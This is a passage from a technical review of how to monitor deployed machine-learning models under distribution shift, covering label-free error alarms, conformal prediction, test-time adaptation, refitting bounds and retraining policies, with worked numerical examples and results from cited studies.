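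This test misses moderate rises. If the second model flags 9% of the new cases, the lower limit is only 8%, so the test raises no alarm. For their main experiments, the researchers used a more sensitive test, which compares the 8% with the 5% of source cases that both had high errors and received a flag. But its guarantee covers only the high errors that the second model catches. These could rise from 5% to 8% of cases while those it misses fell from 5% to 2%, leaving the total at 10%.

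The assumption fails if a shift makes correct predictions look suspicious. The new camera in the earlier example would do this, since it quadrupled the share of correct predictions that broke a rule. In the researchers' own experiments, the share of flags that were mistaken remained fairly stable. It was almost always below 25% after a shift, though it sometimes reached 40%.

Amoukou and colleagues created 7,273 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets by removing groups of cases from the training data and later bringing them back. They counted a shift as harmful if their monitor's test would have raised an alarm when run on the true errors. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 67% of them, and 41% of its alarms were false.

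They also tested the monitor on real differences between American states. They trained a model for each state on 2014 census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, however small, so many of the missed shifts may have been slight.

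Their definition of harm also delays alarms, because it uses the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average has to pass 10% to raise an alarm, which takes another 500 cases even if every label is known. An engineer who wants a faster response has to monitor a recent window instead.

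### Changed customers or a faulty pipeline

Two shifts that look the same can have different effects because their causes differ. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may really be listening less, and more of them are then likely to leave. Or the program that looks up their listening history may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros. In that case, customers are no more likely to leave than before, but the model receives false information about them.

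Existing methods assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, and gives inactive customers more weight in the old, labelled data. The other approach assumes that only the recorded values have changed, so it matches new records with old ones and keeps the old labels. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate of the model's F1 score was from the truth:

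| Actual cause | Assuming no change | Assuming changed customers | Assuming changed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed lookup | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, the method's estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Their own method reproduces both kinds of change in the old data. Suppose the pipeline's records show that customers' ages are missing from 60% of current rows. The method deletes the age from a random 60% of the old rows and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old rows to match current customers on the columns the fault did not affect, such as country. Finally, it runs the model on the altered rows and compares the predictions with the known labels. To estimate the gain from repairing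 the fault, it repeats the test with the ages restored.

For the music service, with missing values and real changes in the customers, the method's estimate of the F1 score was off by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly more accurate estimate than the method did.

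A twelve-week example shows that the size of a data fault can be a poor guide to its harm. In week 6, customer profile lookups failed for many customers, but repairing them would have barely helped the model. A change in how the system recorded payment methods did more damage. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening figures would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision.

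The researchers introduced these faults themselves, and in most of their experiments the method had complete information about which ones were present. It still missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Customers with the same records may have become more likely to leave, a change that no method could have detected from the unlabelled data.

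### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

A hypothetical medical model predicts heart disease for every patient with high blood pressure and for nobody else. It makes predictions for 1,000 new patients, 300 of whom have high blood pressure. In world 1, the disease is as common in each group as it was in the training data. In world 2, a new treatment protects many patients with high blood pressure from heart disease without lowering their blood pressure.

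| Group | Patients | Prediction | Ill in world 1 | Ill in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 300 | ill | 240 | 90 |
| Other patients | 700 | healthy | 70 | 70 |
| **Wrong predictions** | | | **130 (13%)** | **280 (28%)** |

The error rate more than doubles in world 2, but the patients' measurements, the model's predictions, its confidence and the number of rules its predictions break are the same in both worlds. Any monitor that uses only this information must raise an alarm equally often in both worlds. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm in world 1, it has a 1% chance of detecting the harm in world 2, and collecting more unlabelled data can't change this.

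Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of the source data and the new inputs, nobody can work out the accuracy of every possible classifier unless an assumption fixes how the new inputs relate to their labels. For example, the medical model and one that predicts "healthy" for everyone differ only on patients with high blood pressure, so anyone who knew both accuracies could work out how many of those patients were ill. Estimating accuracy for any classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best one.

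Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for conformal prediction sets that must cover every class equally well. They construct two scenarios with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled new inputs. In the first, a class appears only among inputs where the model gives it good scores. In the second, it also appears among inputs where its scores are worse, so covering it requires a looser threshold. A method without new labels can't distinguish the two scenarios, so it must use the looser threshold to cover the class adequately in both, which makes its prediction sets larger than necessary in the first.

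In their experiments, thresholds set on source data worked much better under some shifts than others. They set a separate threshold for each class, aiming for 90% coverage. On corrupted photographs, this gave the worst class 67% coverage, up from 39% with one shared threshold. When they moved a system for recognising human actions to a dataset recorded with different sensors, average coverage was only 49%, and it was almost zero for the worst class.

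### Assumptions that restore an answer

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift restricts the relation between inputs and labels enough to let us calculate the error rate, but the two assumptions can give different error rates. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 new patients have high blood pressure, instead of 300.

Under covariate shift, the share of patients who are ill stays at 80% among those with high blood pressure and 10% among the others. The model makes 100 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second, an overall error rate of 15%.

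Under label shift, the disease has become more common, but ill patients look the same as before. In the source data, 240 of the 310 ill patients and 60 of the 690 healthy ones had high blood pressure. About 601 of the new patients must be ill for 500 to have high blood pressure. The model misses 136 of the ill patients and wrongly predicts disease in 35 healthy ones, an error rate of 17%.

The original error rate was 13%. If we tolerate a rise of up to three percentage points, the shift is harmless under the first assumption and harmful under the second, though the unlabelled data are the same. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves.

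The other methods in this section depend on assumptions of their own:

| Method | What must hold | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting for covariate shift | The same input has the same chance of each label, and the source data include every kind of new input | A new treatment |
| Reweighting for label shift | Each class looks the same as before | A new camera |
| Average thresholded confidence | Mistakes above the threshold are as numerous as right answers below it | Unfamiliar kinds of animal |
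| Learned error estimate | Mistaken flags become no more common | Correct predictions that look unusual |
| Counterfactual testing | The pipeline records its faults, and the unaffected columns capture the relevant change in the population | An unrecorded fault |

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. For example, if some new inputs are unlike any in the source data, simple reweighting of the source data won't correct for the shift. But unlabelled data can't confirm that the relationship between inputs and labels is unchanged, such as whether patients with the same measurements are still as likely to be ill as before. To check that, an engineer needs outside knowledge or some new labels.

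### What a few labels add

A hundred labels would usually be enough to distinguish the two medical worlds. If doctors establish the diagnosis of 100 patients chosen at random, the model should be wrong about 13 of them in world 1 and 28 in world 2. An alarm set to go off at 22 mistakes would give a false alarm less than 1% of the time in world 1 and detect about 93% of cases like world 2. Detecting smaller rises in the error rate would take far more labels, about 3,800 for a rise from 13% to 15% with nearly the same reliability.

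The patients have to be chosen at random. Labelling only the predictions that break a rule would measure the rule's precision, but it would miss all the mistakes that satisfy the rule.

Unlabelled data can make each label go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model label the remaining cases, then use the true labels to correct its bias:

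estimated error = apparent error on unlabelled cases + (true error − apparent error on labelled cases).

The apparent error is the share of predictions that disagree with the second model's labels. Suppose it is 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases and 13% on 100 labelled cases, where the true error is 18%. The estimated true error is then 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%.

The 100 true labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 3.8 points. If the second model's labels lead to a wrong verdict on only 7 of those 100 cases, adding them lowers the standard error to about 2.7 points. Reaching that with true labels alone would take nearly 200 of them.

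Zhang and colleagues turn this estimate into a running monitor, using Amoukou and colleagues' definition of harm. The limit on false alarms holds for any shift and any labelling model, as long as the true labels come from a random sample of the current data. A bad labelling model adds noise and delays the alarm, so the monitor adjusts how much it relies on that model according to past results.

The researchers tested the monitor on an image classifier under increasing noise and on a small language model given harder questions. Each time step included one labelled case and fifteen unlabelled ones, and the allowance for false alarms was 25%, which is generous.

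| Task | True error passes the limit | Alarm from true labels alone | Alarm from the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The combined estimate saved only 30 to 40 labels in each case, although it used thousands of unlabelled examples. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm on the noisy images during the test. Alarms came earlier with better labelling models. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest model.

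Checking every class separately takes many more labels than checking the overall error. Han and colleagues set each class's threshold at one of its labelled scores, chosen to be high enough to cover 90% of the class. Even the largest of m scores is too low with probability 0.9ᵐ. For 95% confidence in all 60 classes at once, their method requires this probability to be at most 1 in 2,400 for each class, which takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total.

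Thresholds set from so few labels produce large prediction sets. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds, which lack the joint guarantee. With 149, they were still 2.3 times as large. Han and colleagues prove that halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes require even more labelling when the labels come from a random sample. If a class makes up one case in a thousand, collecting 74 examples of it means labelling about 74,000 cases.

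## Once rules are being broken, should the model or the bounds be changed?

An engineer can lower a high violation rate by changing the model until its outputs fit the old bounds, or by changing the bounds until they fit the new outputs. Either change can return the rate to 2% while the model makes as many mistakes as before.

### Pushing outputs back inside the bounds

SQRL changes the model. It uses test-time adaptation, which adjusts some of a model's parameters during use, from unlabelled inputs alone. The program needs a loss, a number that it can reduce by small changes to the parameters. For a rule with only a lower bound a, the loss is zero if the statistic φ satisfies the rule and otherwise equals the distance to the bound, up to a maximum of 1. For a rule with two bounds it is

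loss = min{(a − φ)(b − φ), 1} outside the bounds, and 0 inside them.

The program averages this loss over all the rules and calculates how each adjustable parameter affects the average. It then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the average and repeats these steps on another batch.

For the car rule, with bounds of 0.07 and 2.77, a box with a height-to-width ratio of 3.0 has a loss of 2.93 × 0.23, or 0.67. Above a ratio of about 3.1 the loss stays at 1, so a small change in the box doesn't affect it, and the program gets no indication of how to improve. For a statistic in pixels, with bounds of 20 and 1,655, a box less than a thousandth of a pixel too wide would already have the maximum loss. The researchers presumably rescaled such statistics first.

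SQRL adjusts only the batch-normalization layers. Each of these layers subtracts an average from the numbers passing through it, divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by one learned parameter and adds another. These parameters are a small part of the network, which limits how much the adaptation can change. Three of the five models are transformers, which normally use layer normalization instead, so SQRL presumably adjusted those layers in them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that update prompts, small added modules, the inputs or every parameter.

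Naik and colleagues compared their method with five others, none of which uses rules. One recomputes the averages and standard deviations in the batch-normalization layers from the new data. Tent makes a model more confident in its predictions, RPL and CPL train it on its own predictions, and MEMO makes it more confident across altered copies of each input. The last column gives the performance of the best of these methods and the share of violations it removed.

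| Task and measure | Violations removed by SQRL | Performance with SQRL | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 68.7% | 7.7 → 5.2 | 5.6 (CPL, 12.7%) |
| Heart disease, AUC | 38.1% | 80.10 → 80.12 | 80.10 (MEMO, 1.8%) |
| Driving in rain, mAP | 31.4% | 25.49 → 27.01 | 25.70 (RPL, 0.2%) |
| Images, accuracy | 22.2% | 80.47 → 80.51 | 80.51 (Tent, 0.7%) |
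| Financial news, accuracy | 15.7% | 84.02 → 86.08 | 86.08 (Tent, 14.7%) |

Performance improved at least slightly in every task, so removing violations did no harm here. But the size of the improvement was only weakly related to the number of violations removed. On images, Tent matched SQRL's accuracy but left nearly all the violations in place. On financial news, SQRL, Tent and MEMO each classified 20 more of the 969 sentences correctly than the original model did. On intensive-care data, RPL removed more violations than CPL on average (18.7% against 12.7%, though both figures varied a lot between runs), but it lowered the squared error only to 7.4.

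The gap is clearest in heavy rain, which cut the detector's mAP from 56.15 to 25.49. Adaptation recovered only 1.5 of those 31 points, but it reduced violations from 8,108 to about 5,560. The unadapted detector produced 7,673 violations on the same streets in dry weather. Someone comparing only these counts would conclude that the adapted detector worked better in heavy rain than the original did in dry weather, even though its mAP was less than half as high.

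On the dry images, other methods scored higher than SQRL. CPL raised the mAP on Cityscapes to 57.13 and removed 0.2% of the violations, while SQRL raised it to 56.91 and removed 6.1%. On KITTI, where there was no shift to correct, SQRL removed only 0.1% of the violations.

The comparison also favours SQRL in two ways. SQRL adapted the model for up to 60 passes through the data, while the other methods ran for only a few because longer runs can make them overfit. And the program measured the remaining violations on the same test data it used to adapt the model, so the reduction on new data could be smaller.

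### Why filling gaps benefited most

The large improvement on intensive-care data occurs because moving an estimate from outside the bounds to the nearest bound always brings it closer to the true value when that value lies within the bounds, as about 98% of true values should. For example, if a patient's true coma score is 14 and the network estimates 15.6, moving the estimate down to the upper bound of 15 reduces the squared error from 2.56 to 1.

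Replacing each value outside the bounds with the nearest bound would remove every violation without adapting the model. The SQRL comparison doesn't include this method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required changing the network.

Nothing similar holds for most other tasks. If a detector draws a box around a patch of glare and labels it a car, adjusting the box to a plausible shape makes it satisfy the rule, but the detection is still false. A detector can also remove a violation by no longer drawing the box, which helps if the box was false but does harm if it was a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian.

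For heart disease, the program removed 38% of the violations and hardly changed the AUC. AUC depends only on how the network ranks patients, so raising or lowering all the predicted probabilities together would not affect it. That would, however, change how many patients the network labels as ill, and therefore the F1 scores in the rules.

Naik and colleagues also tried adjusting the whole network. This made little difference for images and driving. For heart disease, it removed 30.6% of the violations but made the network much worse at telling who was ill, with the AUC falling from 80.10 to 71.17.

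### A count that has become a target

Before adaptation, violations can indicate errors because the model hasn't been trained to avoid them. In the earlier example, wrong answers broke a rule 21% of the time and right answers 1% of the time, so an error rate of 20% gave a violation rate of 5%. If adaptation moves half of the violating outputs just inside the bounds without correcting any, the violation rate drops to 2.5%, but the error rate is still 20%. An engineer who still uses the old figures of 21% and 1% would calculate an error rate of 7.5%.

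One precaution is to keep some rules out of the loss and monitor them instead. This works only if they check something different from the rules in the loss. For example, a rule on a box's area is a poor check on an adaptation that used its width and height, because changing those also changes the area.

The same problem affects other signals. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that Tent optimises a model for low uncertainty, so its uncertainty falls over time. A monitor that flags predictions above a fixed level of uncertainty will therefore flag fewer, whether or not the model has become more accurate.

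Their solution is to reset the threshold after every update. They run the adapted model on 1,000 labelled images from the original distribution and choose the level of uncertainty that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On the new, unlabelled images, the monitor counts how many predictions exceed that level. For any threshold,

error rate = share flagged − share flagged by mistake + share of errors not flagged.

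Only the share flagged can be observed. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, averaged over the time since monitoring began, mistaken flags exceed missed errors by no more than the share of mistaken flags on the original data. This assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues, whose label-free alarm they extend, because missed errors can now offset additional mistaken flags. If it holds, the error rate is again at least the share flagged now minus the share flagged by mistake on the original data. The monitor also subtracts a margin for chance, which in these experiments kept the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 20%.

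Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods and allowed error to rise by five percentage points. The monitor raised no alarm on ordinary photographs or on satellite images, where the error rate rose gradually but stayed within the limit. On photographs with severe noise, it raised the alarm within 25 steps for every method. When the researchers increased the noise gradually, Tent delayed the point at which error passed the limit but did not prevent it, and the alarm came soon after one based on the true labels.

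They also made a model collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate. After a few updates the model gave every image the same label, and the monitor soon detected this. The monitor's access to labelled images probably helped, since a collapsed model gets nearly all of those wrong too. Checking an adapted model on old labelled data is a sensible precaution for SQRL as well, though it can't reveal mistakes that occur only on the new inputs.

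For methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty varied too little between right and wrong answers, and the monitor's alarm failed under severe shifts until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different measure. The assumption also failed for an unadapted model under severe noise. Checking this assumption, like checking the others behind label-free methods, requires labels from the new data.

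### Fitting the bounds to the model's outputs

Refitting the bounds to a model's current outputs requires no labels. A program sets the new bounds at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the new predictions, so the violation rate on those predictions returns to 2% by construction.

In the earlier night drive, 120 of 1,000 predicted boxes broke the length rule, and 108 of those were wrong. Refitting the bounds would leave about 20 boxes outside them. At least 88 wrong boxes that the old rule had flagged would pass, and the error rate would still be 20%.

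New bounds of this kind help detect the next change because they describe how the model behaves now. But if a program refits them every week while a camera slowly loses focus, each set is fitted to outputs that already include the previous week's errors, and no single week looks unusual. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, guard against this in their checks for corrupted inputs by updating the baseline only with data that pass. This method can't be used unchanged for a quantile rule. If each refit drops the 2% of values outside the bounds and then excludes 2% of what remains, the bounds keep narrowing, and after 35 rounds they would cover only about half of the original distribution.

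Conformal prediction gives direct evidence of what refitting can hide. In the work mentioned earlier, Siahkali and colleagues set a new threshold from a classifier's own predictions. They scored each label by subtracting the model's output for that label from its output for the strongest competing label. The predicted label therefore scores below zero, and every other label scores above zero. With a target of 80%, the new threshold is below zero, so the prediction set contains only the predicted label for about 80% of images and is empty for the rest.

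The average set size is then 0.8 under any shift, however bad the predictions are, and coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. The table shows coverage under the strongest shift in their main experiments, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| Images | Old threshold | Refitted to predictions | Refitted to predictions and random labels | Refitted to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
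| Digits (MNIST) | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

Refitting the threshold to the predictions on CIFAR-100 did more harm than leaving it alone. Without true labels, an engineer would have seen only that the sets had the expected average size.

The lower bound on coverage that Siahkali and colleagues proved, mentioned earlier, is

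coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − Kρ.

Here 1 − α is the target, and L is the classifier's average loss on the original data. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer with a comfortable margin over the strongest competitor, and between 0 and 1 for a right answer with a narrow margin. K limits how quickly that margin can change as an input changes, and ρ is the average distance that the inputs of each class have moved. The proof assumes that every class is as common as before, in addition to the limit on how far each class can move.

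With a target of 80%, a loss of 0.15 and a value of 0.10 for Kρ, coverage is at least 55%. Even without a shift, the bound would be 65%, because the classifier's mistakes still lower it. The bound therefore limits how far coverage can fall when predictions are used as labels, but it doesn't guarantee the target coverage.

Their improved version, in the fourth column, keeps the predicted label when the classifier is confident and substitutes a random label when it isn't. Random labels usually have higher scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The program uses labelled source data to choose how uncertain a prediction must be before it is replaced. Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is never lower than with predictions alone, but it can still fall short of the target, as it did on digits, or overshoot it. Under a mild shift on CIFAR-100, coverage was 93% with 15 labels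 per set, when 6 would have been enough for 80%.

### Reweighting the correct answers

Bounds fitted to correct answers don't absorb the model's mistakes. Under covariate shift, a program can estimate such bounds from old labelled data by giving more weight to the examples that resemble the new inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* introduced this for conformal prediction in 2019, with weights proportional to the likelihood ratio

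w(x) = (probability of x in the new data) / (probability of x in the old data).

Suppose an engineer learned an upper bound on the width of a car's box from 1,000 correct boxes, 200 from city streets and 800 from motorways. The car now spends 80% of its time in the city. Each city box gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each motorway box a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

| Upper bound | City boxes above it | Motorway boxes above it | Share above it, unweighted | Share above it, weighted |
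|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels | 12 | 8 | 2% | 5% |
| 250 pixels | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 2% |

5% of correct boxes would now break the old bound of 200 pixels, so the engineer should raise it to 250. If the car had moved to quieter roads instead, the weighted bound would have fallen. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the same effect for conformal thresholds, which grow when difficult inputs become more common and shrink when easy ones do.

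The new bound depends mostly on 200 city boxes, and only five of them lie above it. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 308 instead of 1,000. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage therefore varies more from one sample to another than it would with the same number of unweighted examples.

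A large weight need not reduce the effective sample size much if few cases have it. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group has a weight of about 21 and everything else about 0.99. These weights imply that the group makes up only about one in 2,000 cases in the old data, and the formula above puts the effective sample size at roughly 80% of the original. A guarantee based on the largest weight would instead treat the sample as 21 times smaller.

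Estimating the weights is harder for photographs than for two kinds of road. When Correia and Louizos estimated likelihood ratios for the most severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, coverage rose from 30% to only 48%, against a target of 90%. On wildlife-camera photographs, it stayed at 80%. The weights they learned by minimising their own bound, as described earlier, worked much better on both sets of photographs.

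Labels that arrive during use can show when reweighting has failed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that keeps two running scores of the kind described earlier, which grow when the data depart from what the engineer expects. The first uses only the inputs, and when it rises the program begins to reweight. The second compares each new label with the reweighted old ones. If only the first score rises, the reweighting is correcting for the shift. If both rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the second rises, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

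On medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues simulated a harmless shift that made the predictions easier. An ordinary monitor raised an alarm, while theirs narrowed its prediction intervals and did not. On photographs with altered brightness, their monitor adapted to the two milder levels and raised an alarm at the most severe one. In three experiments with harmful shifts, it raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases. A comparable test that tracked how often the intervals missed the correct answer took 537 to 803.

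### Updating the bounds as labels arrive

If the correct answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a program can adjust the bounds continually without estimating any weights. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) does this with a single number. In the terms of a quantile rule, the bounds at step t leave out a share δₜ of the correct answers seen so far, and after each new correct answer the program sets

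δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − vₜ),

where vₜ is 1 if that answer fell outside the bounds and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.005, a violation lowers δₜ by 0.0049, which widens the bounds, and every other answer raises it by 0.0001. The two effects balance when one answer in 50 is a violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps. Everything between the first value and the last cancels, leaving

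average violation rate − δ = (δ₁ − δₜ₊₁ at the last step) / (γT).

δₜ can't move far below 0 or above 1. Below 0 the bounds accept everything, so no violation can lower it further, and above 1 they reject everything, so it can only fall. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. With the step size above, the average rate is within 2 percentage points of δ after 10,000 answers and within 0.2 points after 100,000. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) emphasises, this requires no assumption about the distribution of the data.

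A larger step size adapts faster but makes the bounds unstable. With γ = 0.05, one violation takes δₜ from 0.02 to −0.029, and the bounds then accept the next 30 answers whatever they are. The long-run average is still correct, but bounds that accept everything for a while after each violation are of little use for finding errors. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) developed a version that adapts to shifts of unknown and changing size, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to speed up adaptation.

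The guarantee also depends on whether the program gives the formula correct answers or the model's own predictions. Correct answers make the bounds adjust when the true values change. If the program used the predictions, the formula would hold the violation rate at 2% for any model, including one that had collapsed.

### Choosing a response

The choice depends on whether correct answers still satisfy the rule and whether the model makes more mistakes than before. A small random sample of new labels can show both. If the length rule still fits, about 2 of 100 correct boxes will break it, compared with about 60 in the earlier example of longer cars.

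| Correct answers | Model's error rate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Still satisfy the rule | Has not risen | Leave both alone and measure a new baseline count |
| Still satisfy the rule | Has risen | Keep the bounds, and adapt or retrain the model |
| Break the rule | Has not risen | Refit the bounds to correct answers |
| Break the rule | Has risen | Retrain the model on new labels, then refit the bounds to them |

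Adapting a model to outdated rules could make it less accurate. The detector retrained on longer cars broke the length rule with 600 of its 1,000 boxes, but 570 of those 600 were correct. SQRL's loss would push the detector to draw shorter boxes around cars it had measured correctly.

Adaptation suits a shift that leaves correct answers unchanged, such as nightfall or rain, when labels for retraining aren't available yet. Reweighting suits a new mix of familiar inputs, and online updating suits tasks such as forecasting demand, where the true values soon become known. Without any labels, it is usually safest to keep the old bounds as an alarm and start collecting labels. An engineer who also refits the bounds to the model's outputs should keep checking the original bounds too.

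Retraining is the lasting fix when a model's errors have risen, but it can make things worse, for example if a broken sensor caused the violations and the new model learns from that sensor's readings. Sadeghian and colleagues' system therefore retrains only if a detector has found a change, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has measurably fallen. Otherwise it alerts a person. It tests a new model on a fifth of incoming cases, then on all of them, and restores the old model if the new one does worse. If the inputs look corrupted during the trial, it also restores the old model and normally blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row are clean.

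These precautions did not always help. The researchers compared the system with six simpler policies on 13 streams of data, counting both prediction errors and a penalty for each response. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies that retrained often did best. When it was higher, the cautious system beat periodic retraining, retraining after every detected change and doing nothing, but only on four streams and within a limited range of penalties. It retrained unnecessarily between an eighth and a third as often as a policy that retrained whenever the detector fired. On the stream designed to test corrupted inputs, it restored the old model as intended but did worse than policies that simply retrained. Trying out new models also worsened the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams, though in that comparison the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for a single wrong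 prediction.

Replacing a model cautiously also takes time. With labels arriving 800 cases late, the system needs about 2,700 cases to collect enough of them and another 3,700 to try out the new model. If the data change again within those 6,400 cases, the new model is out of date before it takes over. The old model normally handles most cases in the meantime. That may be acceptable for a music recommender, but if mistakes could injure someone, the engineer should stop using the old model until a replacement has passed its tests.
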